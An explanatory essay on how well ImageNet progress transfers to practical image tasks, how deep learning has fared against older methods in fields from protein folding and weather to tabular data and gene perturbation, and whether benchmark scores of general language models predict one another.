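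Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noted that all 12 datasets in Kornblith's earlier study had come from the web, often through the same search engines as ImageNet. So they looked beyond medicine and chose six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose, then fine-tuned 19 ImageNet networks on each, with extensive tuning. The table shows how much the score rose, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every ten extra points of ImageNet accuracy among networks already above 70% on ImageNet.

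| Images | Task | Gain per ten ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope slides | Locate proteins in cells | 2.9 |
| Camera traps | Identify wild animals | 1.1 |
| Skin photographs | Detect melanoma | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaves | Diagnose plant disease | 0.2 |
| Retinal photographs | Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Satellite images | Classify land use | 0.0 |

A flat line could mean that a task has no room left for improvement. The satellite images have almost none, since most networks scored over 99% on them. Scores on the retinal photographs could still improve. Fang and colleagues gained at least 3 points with larger images, extra data and more variation in the training pictures, and the winner of the public contest on that dataset did better still. With Fang and colleagues' changes, ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than ResNet-152, a deeper version that is better on ImageNet.

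When Fang and colleagues included the weaker networks, such as AlexNet, higher ImageNet accuracy went with higher scores on all six datasets. Progress in the first few years after 2012 therefore seems to have carried over to practical images much better than later refinements did.

Part of the reason may be that later networks were learning ImageNet's quirks. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced new labels for the test photographs to correct mistakes and omissions in the originals. Gains on the old labels closely matched gains on the new ones for the less accurate half of the networks, but less closely for the more accurate half. This need not contradict Recht and colleagues, who found no such weakening, because they had copied the original labelling process and their test set probably shared many of its quirks.

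### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because some studies measure absolute accuracy and others measure how models rank. Absolute accuracy doesn't carry over reliably even to new Flickr photographs in the same categories, so nobody can use ImageNet to predict a model's error rate in a hospital. Rankings carry over more reliably. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) compare benchmarks to psychological tests, whose users must justify each step from a score to a broader conclusion. They conclude that ImageNet can support claims about which models are better on other image tasks, but not about their absolute error. However, the datasets they rely on for the claim about rankings consist largely of web photographs, and Fang and colleagues' results suggest limiting it to such images, at least when comparing recent networks.

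How useful a trained network is for other tasks is a separate question from how well its design ranks. ImageNot was nearly as good as ImageNet for ranking designs but worse for pretraining, probably because of its noisy labels. A network can also be a good starting point for medical images even if a higher ImageNet score wouldn't make it a better one. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) reports that DINOv3, a much newer network trained only on natural images, beat some specialised medical models on several tasks without being retrained on medical images. Larger versions did not reliably do better.

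Distance from web photographs explains part of the pattern. Fang and colleagues measured statistically how much sets of images differ, and their six datasets were further from ImageNet than Kornblith's 12. But better networks helped most on the protein slides, which look nothing like ImageNet's pictures, and barely helped on the cassava leaves, which are ordinary colour photographs. On Tuggener and colleagues' landscapes, also ordinary photographs, the ImageNet ranking was nearly reversed. The number of categories and the room left for improvement also matter, and a developer can check both before choosing a network. For four of the six practical datasets, a network's average score on the other five was a better guide than its ImageNet score.

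Grosse was too pessimistic about whether rankings would carry over, at least for large differences between designs on large sets of web photographs. He was mostly right about the practical datasets. His other prediction, that trade-offs would carry over, has been more accurate. For images of both retinas and aircraft, pretraining helped most when labelled images were scarce and much less as they became plentiful.

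## How deep learning has fared in other domains

In 2017 the blogger srconstantin plotted the best scores in several fields over time and looked for a jump when neural networks arrived. Speech and image recognition each had one. Question answering and paraphrase detection kept improving at their old pace, and a new chess engine built on deep learning was only about as strong as ordinary engines of the late 1990s. srconstantin guessed that deep learning might work better on sensory data, such as images and sound, than on symbols.

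The guess fitted the evidence of the time but turned out to be wrong. Before the end of that year, DeepMind's AlphaZero had beaten one of the strongest conventional chess engines. Two of deep learning's biggest later successes, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, involve neither pictures nor sound. In other fields with plenty of numerical data, deep learning had little success for years, and in some it still has little.

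### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested computer predictions of these shapes every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can tune a program on the answers. If the shape of a related protein had already been measured, older programs copied it. Otherwise they pieced together fragments of known structures and searched for a stable arrangement.

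Image recognition contributed directly to the method that replaced these programs. Amino acids that touch in a folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so related sequences hold clues about which pairs are close. Around 2016 Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago arranged these clues in a grid, with one cell for each pair, and treated the grid as a picture. They predicted which pairs touch using a residual network, the type that had won the ImageNet contest in 2015. DeepMind's first AlphaFold used the same type of network to predict the distance between the amino acids in each pair. It won CASP in 2018, predicting 24 of the 43 hardest structures to a good standard, compared with 14 for the next best group.

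In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold won by a much larger margin. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind had by then replaced the image-style network with one based on attention, a technique from machine translation that lets a network relate any part of its input to any other, and had added geometry specific to proteins. Deep learning had first taken the lead with a design borrowed from image recognition, but the larger win needed one made mostly for the task.

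AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind small molecules, which include most drugs. On 428 recent structures, it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of the right position about 76% of the time. A standard docking program did so about 52% of the time, even though it started from the protein's measured shape. But many of the test cases resembled something in AlphaFold 3's training data. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Škrinjar and colleagues sorted about 2,600 newer structures by their similarity to that data. AlphaFold 3 and models patterned on it did much worse on the structures that were unlike the training data.

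Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered proteins so that a drug could no longer bind in its usual place, but the programs often still put it there. This suggests that the programs had learned what known complexes look like better than the forces involved. The weakness may be shrinking, since Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, reported in February 2026 that its newer system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a test of unfamiliar cases.

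### Weather

Conventional weather forecasting divides the atmosphere into a grid, estimates current conditions in each cell, and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how they will change. Deep learning had a strong baseline to beat, because forecasters had been extending the useful range of their predictions by roughly a day per decade.

Neural networks caught up in weather forecasting in 2022 and 2023. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a DeepMind model trained on 39 years of past weather. GraphCast was more accurate than the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, widely considered the world's best, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast lead time. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

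The European centre put its own AI system, AIFS, into operation in February 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures and said each forecast used about a thousand times less energy. In July it added a version that makes many slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is. The centre kept its physics-based model running, partly because AIFS depends on it. AIFS was trained on data from a physical model that fills the gaps between past observations, and each new forecast starts from the physics-based system's estimate of current conditions.

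Deep learning models have more trouble forecasting rare weather events. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that the European centre's physical model was still better than AI models at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all strong tropical cyclones from one network's training data, and the network failed to forecast the strongest ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast them there, because it applied what it had learned from storms elsewhere. The network could therefore generalize from one region to another, but not to storms stronger than any in its training data.

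### Fluid equations and weak baselines

Weather is a problem in fluid dynamics, and many papers report that neural networks also speed up the solution of other fluid equations, sometimes by factors of a thousand or more. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 such papers, excluding weather. Of the 76 that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 had compared their network with a weak baseline.

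The papers contained two kinds of unfair comparison. Researchers often timed a fast, rough network against the slow, precise solver that had produced its training data. Standard solvers can also run faster if the user accepts a rougher answer, for instance by using a coarser grid, so a fair comparison requires equal accuracy or equal running time. Other researchers compared their network with an inefficient solver when specialists in that equation had a much faster one.

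McGreivy and Hakim reran ten published results with better baselines, and the standard method beat the neural network in seven. In one widely cited case, a thousandfold speedup shrank to sevenfold. In another, a network that was supposedly a thousand times faster was actually ten times slower. The ten results came mostly from well-known papers on simple problems, so they don't give a failure rate for the whole field.

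Unfavourable results were also hard to find in abstracts. Among the 76 papers that claimed an advantage in speed or cost, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim compared them with a sample of 60 papers on a type of network known to be slower than standard solvers, and only 8% of those abstracts mentioned that it was slower.

Weather forecasting largely avoided this problem because everyone knew which model to beat. Researchers could compare their networks with the European centre's forecasts for the same dates, and the centre had good reason to check the results before relying on them. McGreivy and Hakim recommend contests modeled on CASP, in which specialists set the problem and the answer can be checked.

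### AlphaGo's methods outside games

AlphaGo combined neural networks with search, and its successor AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. These methods work when a program can compute exactly what each move leads to and determine who has won. In most practical problems, a program can do neither, so the methods have done best where researchers could turn a problem into a game with an exact score.

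Deep learning has also been used to find faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in seven, and applying his method twice handles 4-by-4 matrices in 49. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi et al., 2022) turned the search for faster methods into a single-player game in which the goal is to use the fewest moves. Its system, AlphaTensor, reduced the 4-by-4 case to 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic limited to 0 and 1. In the same arithmetic, it found a method for 5-by-5 matrices that takes 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from that method and reached 95 with a search that used no neural network.

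Related systems from DeepMind found faster routines for sorting very short lists, which programmers added to a standard C++ library, and cut the data needed for some YouTube videos by about 4%. In 2024 AlphaProof treated mathematical proof as a game, using a separate program to check its proofs. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although language models working in ordinary prose reached gold a year later. AlphaGo's methods did carry over, but to problems that, like Go, have exact rules.

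### Tables of mixed data

Tables with columns such as age, income and postcode are among the most common kinds of data in business and medicine, and for years neural networks did poorly on them. The leading method was gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of decision trees and was also part of the winning Merck entry. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly with about 10,000 training rows. The tree-based models performed better regardless of how much each kind of model was tuned.

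The researchers traced part of the gap to inductive bias. Each column in a table usually has its own meaning, and a tree uses one column at a time. A standard network starts by mixing all the columns, so it benefits little from their separate meanings. When the researchers replaced the columns with random mixtures of them, the trees got much worse while the networks hardly changed, and the networks then outperformed the trees. Useless columns also hurt the networks more, and the networks had trouble with abrupt thresholds, such as a rule that changes at a certain age.

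TabPFN improved deep learning's results on tables by learning a better inductive bias. Its developers generated millions of artificial tables, each from a random set of rules connecting the columns, and trained a transformer to fill in missing answers. Given a real table in which some rows have known answers, the trained network predicts the rest in a single pass without adjusting its weights. Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, showed that on tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took seconds to outperform a combination of older methods tuned for four hours.

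Pretrained models of this kind now lead the standard benchmarks. One such benchmark, TabArena, has 51 datasets that its makers chose from 1,053 as representative of real tables, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the developer Prior Labs, states that by September 2026 every method in TabArena's top ten was either a pretrained table model or an automated system that tunes and combines many methods. The most accurate version of TabPFN won 96% of its comparisons with the best method that was not a pretrained table model. TabPFN's size limit had also risen from 1,000 rows in the first version to a million.

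TabPFN's lead is less secure when the new rows differ from the training data. The BeyondArena benchmark tests predictions for a hospital or country missing from the training data, or for a later period. On those tasks and on very large tables, *TabPFN-3.5* ranks carefully tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks above its own model. When the largest tables are left out, the two perform about equally well on shifted data. Tree-based models no longer rank first on these tasks either.

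Deep learning has begun to outperform tree-based models in lending, where trees were the usual choice. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3, a deep learning model, with CatBoost, a leading gradient-boosted tree method. TabPFN-3 was better at predicting who would default in 13 of 14 datasets, and better at predicting how much the lender would lose in 6 of 7. Doing better than trees doesn't by itself mean that TabPFN-3 predicts default well.

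Deep learning took more than a decade after AlexNet to beat other methods on tabular data. TabPFN, a model for such data, uses the transformer design and the idea of pretraining one large network for many tasks, both of which came from work on language, but none of its training data came from text or photographs. The design and the pretraining idea were of little use for tables until someone invented a suitable source of training data.

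### Medical images

Medical images look like the easiest place to extend deep learning's success on ImageNet. The older software for finding suspicious spots on mammograms was a weak baseline. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied about 324,000 American women and found that it did not make radiologists more accurate. Deep learning was better by 2016, when Gulshan and colleagues at Google reported that a network matched eye specialists at spotting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

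Results in clinics were less impressive. Beede and colleagues (2020) found that when Google's eye system went into 11 clinics in Thailand, it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images because their quality was too low. Nurses had taken many of them in rooms that were not dark enough. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that they often did worse on patients from other hospitals. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, so it could base its predictions on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia rather than on signs of the disease.

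The best evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI support. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI highlighted suspicious areas and helped decide whether a mammogram needed one reader or two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%.

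In those percentages, a missed cancer is one found between screenings. Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from extra cancers found at screening, some of which may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. Even so, the AI group did at least as well with far less work from radiologists.

The trial also shows why Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists went wrong. Radiologists in the trial still read every mammogram, even with AI support. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, as Mousa (2025) reports in *The algorithm will see you now*, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Reading scans takes up only part of a radiologist's working day, and demand for scans has grown. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025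 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Swedish result partly supports him on image analysis.

### The effect of changing a gene

Biologists can lower or raise the activity of one gene in a cell and measure how thousands of other genes respond. The possible combinations of genes and cell types far exceed what laboratories can test, so a program that predicted the responses would be valuable in drug research. Several groups have trained large networks on data from millions of cells for this purpose, by analogy with language models trained on text.

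Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models against deliberately crude rivals. In one test, the models learned from experiments that raised the activity of 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and then predicted the effects of 62 other pairs. The crude rival added the two separate effects together:

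predicted activity = activity with A raised + activity with B raised − normal activity.

Every deep learning model predicted the effect of changing two genes together with substantially larger error than simply adding the effects of changing each gene alone. Addition cannot predict the cases biologists care most about, where the combined effect differs from the sum. But the deep learning models were no better at finding those cases than a rule that always predicts normal gene activity.

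For single genes the models had never seen altered, one rival simply predicted the average response in the training data. Another was a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b.

Y holds the activity of every measured gene after every alteration, and b holds each gene's average. G and P summarise each measured gene and each altered gene in ten numbers, so W, which connects them, has only 100 numbers to fit. No deep learning model consistently beat either baseline. The best method was the linear model with P taken from experiments on a different cell line. Data on altered genes helped much more than data from millions of ordinary cells.

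Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. As precautions, they chose datasets that the models' developers had used and asked those developers to check the code for the comparison. Some earlier comparisons had made the networks look good by using weak baselines, much as in the fluid papers.

In predicting how cells respond to gene changes, the choice of measure also made a deep learning model look more accurate than it was. *The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) reports that on 509 unseen gene changes, the gene activity predicted by a network called GEARS had a correlation of 0.977 with the measured activity. Most genes hardly respond to any one change, so a model can score this well by describing a normal cell. When Gao subtracted normal activity and compared only the changes in activity, the correlation fell to 0.076, while predicting the same average change every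 time scored 0.267. Retraining GEARS to match the changes in activity raised its score to about 0.22, still below the score for predicting the average change.

Gao also reports that the retrained model carried over well from leukaemia cells to lung cancer cells. This looks like a mistake, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues list both datasets as coming from the same leukaemia cell line.

Some researchers do not accept that the networks have failed. *VCBench* (2026) notes that measures focused on the response to a particular gene can reveal advantages of deep learning. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use.

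In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held the first Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest on stem cells with 300 altered genes. Over 1,200 teams submitted results. The institute concluded in its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that models were not yet consistently beating naive baselines. The winners combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene responds. The company Turbine came 15th with an entry based on a regression model from 1970, which it describes in *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

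In 2026 the organisers made the task harder by using cell lines in which entrants had never seen a gene altered. They were aiming for an "AlphaFold and ImageNet moment" (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). A score of 0 means predicting the average response, and 1 means doing as well as a repeat of the real experiment. Wang, Yuan and colleagues report in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) that the median score on the practice leaderboard was 0.071. They scored 0.108 just by averaging the responses of related cell lines from public data, which would have beaten more than half of the 1,458 teams.

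DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the gene-sequencing company Illumina won the Arc virtual cell competition with a score of 0.4399, well ahead of the second-placed team's 0.3348. Illumina's success owed a lot to data, and the company (2026) announced the win as "powered by" its Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 cell lines. The second-placed team, two independent researchers, carefully combined 222 public datasets. Both teams started with responses measured in other cells and adjusted them to the new ones. Of the top five teams, only the third-placed one relied on a large pretrained network, and it too corrected the network's output with experimental results.

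The leading models were weakest at predicting how responses differ between cell types. In real cell lines, the same gene change produced responses with a similarity of 0.55, but the top ten models predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. Some also predicted hundreds of affected genes where experiments typically found a few dozen. One of Arc's advisers said the models did not yet offer much more than looking up a real measurement in another cell line.

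A newer result partly overturns the negative verdict. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh et al., 2026) describes a language model from Google DeepMind and its partners. The model was trained on data from 564 million cells and predicts only how a response differs from the average. Across 32 tests covering drugs, genes and immune signals, CellGemma captured 49% of the recoverable signal, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

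The improvement was smaller for genes. For unseen genes in four cell lines, correlations with the measured changes were 0.34 to 0.56 for the average response and 0.45 to 0.60 for CellGemma. On the stem cells from the 2025 contest, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.16. The eight competing methods did not include the rule that had beaten every network on pairs, which is to add the two genes' effects together. CellGemma therefore shows that a large network can beat the average response in many settings, but it has not yet been shown to beat every simple rule.

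### People's lives

For the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik and colleagues (2020) asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, including school grades, eviction, and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams received data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables from the child's birth to age nine. They also saw the outcomes for half the families and could use any method, from regression to neural networks.

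The organisers scored predictions on families they had held back:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the training average).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a regression on four variables a sociologist had chosen, such as the mother's education.

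The number of families was small for deep learning, so more data might help. Savcisens and colleagues tested this in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), with records of jobs, income and health for millions of Danes. They arranged each person's records in order, like words in a sentence, and trained a transformer to predict who would die within four years. On their measure, it did about 11% better than the next best method. This is an improvement, but death in middle age often follows an illness that is already in the records, so the result is weak evidence that a model could predict whether a nine-year-old will later be evicted.

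Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households. They found that some outcomes had depended on events after the data ended, and others on things the survey had never asked about. Better questions would help only with the second kind.

### What separates the successes

| Domain | Older method | When deep learning overtook it | Position in 2025 and 2026 |
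|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Related proteins and fragments | 2018 | Far ahead, but weaker on unfamiliar drug binding |
| Weather | Physics-based simulation | 2022–2023 | In daily use beside the physical model, which is better on record extremes |
| Game-like problems outside games | Algorithms designed by people | From 2022, in particular problems | Works where a program can check the answer |
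| Tables | Gradient-boosted trees | 2025 | Leads standard benchmarks, less secure on shifted data |
| Medical images | Older detection software | About 2016 | Helps radiologists but has not replaced them |
| Gene changes | Averages, sums and linear models | First broad win in December 2026 | Ahead of the average, unproven against other simple rules |
| Life outcomes | Regression with a few variables | Not yet for most outcomes | Slight gains, larger for mortality |

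Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of several features, but some features explain the pattern better than others. The amount of data matters, provided it is the relevant kind of data that is counted. CellGemma learned from 564 million cells, but its fine-tuning data covered only 15,905 different interventions, a tiny share of the possible combinations of intervention and cell type. Funders seem to agree that this shortage is the bottleneck. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced commitments of $1.8 billion for AI-ready biological data, a total that appears to include over $500 million of earlier federal spending. TabPFN shows that deep learning can succeed despite a shortage of real data if realistic artificial data are easy to make.

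Regular structure helps to explain which fields changed first. The same physics holds everywhere in the atmosphere and the same chemistry in every protein, so what a network learns from one part of the data applies to the rest. Columns in a table have no such regularity, and deep learning won much later on that kind of data. A clear right answer is useful for comparing methods and essential for AlphaGo's method, but it doesn't guarantee success. For example, hardly anyone could predict whether a family would be evicted, even though the outcome was clear.

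Deep learning's weak results differ from its strong ones mainly in how noisy or incomplete the data are. A protein's sequence largely determines its structure, and today's weather largely determines tomorrow's. By contrast, repeated gene experiments often agree only modestly, and what a survey records about a child at age nine does not determine most of what happens to them as a teenager. When so little of an outcome is predictable, a simple method may already capture most of the predictable part.

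The sophistication of the older method was a poor predictor of whether deep learning would beat it. Weather forecasters had developed their methods over decades using vast computing power, yet neural networks overtook those methods within about two years of the first serious attempts. In gene prediction, neural networks had difficulty for years doing better than an average.

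## Whether strength in one area predicts strength in another for today's general models

In 2012 Microsoft's network could transcribe speech and Toronto's could sort photographs, but neither could do both. Whether deep learning would carry over to other tasks depended on whether researchers could retrain it for them. Since ChatGPT, companies have sold a single trained model for translation, programming, legal questions and much more. People who use such a model also need to know whether a high score on one kind of task means it is good at another.

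Google announced its Gemini 3 model with a table of nineteen benchmarks on which it held the best score. A hospital that wants summaries of patient records won't find that task in such a table, so the scores are useful to it only if a model's scores on different tasks tend to rise together.

### One number for many benchmarks

Models that score well on one task tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means both put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A benchmark therefore predicts rankings in other categories almost as well as in its own.

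Epoch AI also combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average would be misleading because few models have taken every test, and some tests are much harder than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to stitch the results together. In simplified form, the method assumes that

score of model m on benchmark b ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b (C_m − D_b))),

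where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, has 150. One number per model turns out to reproduce most of the individual scores well.

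Principal component analysis tests the same idea without assuming that a single capability exists. It starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. The second captures the most of what is left, and so on. If eight benchmarks measured eight unrelated skills equally well, each component would capture about an eighth of the variation. If every model that was better at one task were better at all the others to the same degree, the first component would capture all of it.

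Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied this to the scores of 77 language models on standard tests, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and programming. The first component, which was close to an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The second gave extra weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly to programming.

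The first component also followed the amount of computing used in training. Within a family of models that one developer built in the same way, the relationship was close to

S = θ log C + ν,

where S is the component, C is the computing, and θ and ν are constants for that family. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore raised S by about the same amount. Ruan and colleagues used such components to predict how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a series of actions, using only results from models weaker than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The predictions were accurate, which is good evidence that simple tests can be informative about more complicated work.

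The size of the common factor depends on which models and tests are included. Epoch AI found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the first component captured only about half the variation in newer and more varied benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues cite one earlier study that found a single factor and another that found three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to tests that leave out many kinds of ability, and an untested ability can't lower the correlation.

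### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI warns that scores on different tests will tend to correlate when they cover models released over a long period, because newer models have usually had more computing and more data. Its own correlations include results for models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model would outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren of all ages, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, but it predicts very little among children of the same age.

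Comparing models released at about the same time removes much of this effect, and the leading models then look less alike. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record 170 points on mathematics benchmarks alone, but 164 on software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did best overall on GDPx, a test of professional work in 11 domains, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. These differences are real but fairly small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points and about 14 months apart, so a three-point gap represents roughly two months of progress.

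Developers' choices are another reason for the correlation. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation with a "contingent" one. In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers train models in each because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

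The second component was high for models that were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weaker at video and advanced mathematics. An Epoch AI researcher's colleague pointed out that this combination described Claude, Anthropic's model. Five Claude models had the highest values, and five OpenAI models had the lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on tasks with many steps, and its models did not become equally good at mathematics as a result. This is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, though the component was only borderline significant.

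Both explanations predict that the next general model will be better at tasks developers care about. Their predictions differ for tasks that no developer has trained a model to do, where a prediction would be most valuable. Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores on an unusual new benchmark follow the common factor, but admits that outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

### Training on mathematics alone

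A more direct test is to train a model on one subject and measure how its performance on other subjects changes. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. They trained two copies using only mathematics problems. One copy imitated worked solutions from a larger model. The other attempted the problems itself and received a reward for each correct answer, a form of reinforcement learning.

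| Average score on four tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods improved the model's mathematics by a similar amount. But the copy that learned by imitation became much worse at ordinary tasks such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions about format. The copy that learned by reinforcement became somewhat better at them. (The paper prints 60.0 for this copy's average on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

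The averages overstate the gains in other reasoning, because most of the gains come from one planning test. The original model scored 10.7 on it, and every trained version scored above 65. Since every kind of training produced such a large jump, the original model may have been failing to give answers in the expected form. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning raised the average by about 9.5 points and imitation raised it by about one. In mathematics, reinforcement learning raised scores by 26 points and imitation raised them by 22.

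Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 existing models of various sizes. They attribute it to how much training changes a model. Reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already gives, so most of its behaviour stays the same. The probabilities assigned to possible next words changed much more in the copy that learned by imitation than in the one trained by reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly changed the use of logical words such as "but" and "so".

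Some skill in mathematics therefore carries over, but how much depends on the training method, which you can't tell from a mathematics score. Two models could have nearly the same score even if one had lost half its ability to do everyday tasks. The controlled experiment used one fairly small model, and large developers train on many subjects at once, partly to prevent such losses. This mixed training makes a commercial model more dependable, but it also makes it impossible for outsiders to tell which subject produced which improvement.

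### How long a task a model can finish

Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, uses time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it with the formula

log odds of success = β log₂(h / t),

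where h is the horizon, t is the time a person needs, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software tasks β is about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed on about 77% of 25-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate but about two years behind. Tesla's driving software was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling around every 20 months.

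The same generation of models could thus do an hour or two of programming but only a minute or two of form-filling. People find form-filling easier, so human difficulty was a poor guide to what the models could do. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, since they accounted for 75% of the failures that the makers of one of these benchmarks examined. Computer use has since improved a great deal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of this skill. That figure can't be converted into a time horizon, but it suggests that models' weakness in a domain needn't last long.

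METR's estimates are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no record of how long people took, so METR estimated the times. The sample also leaves out most of the economy, including management and nursing, and favours work that a computer can score easily, which is the easiest kind to train on. Length isn't a useful measure for some tasks. For example, models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones.

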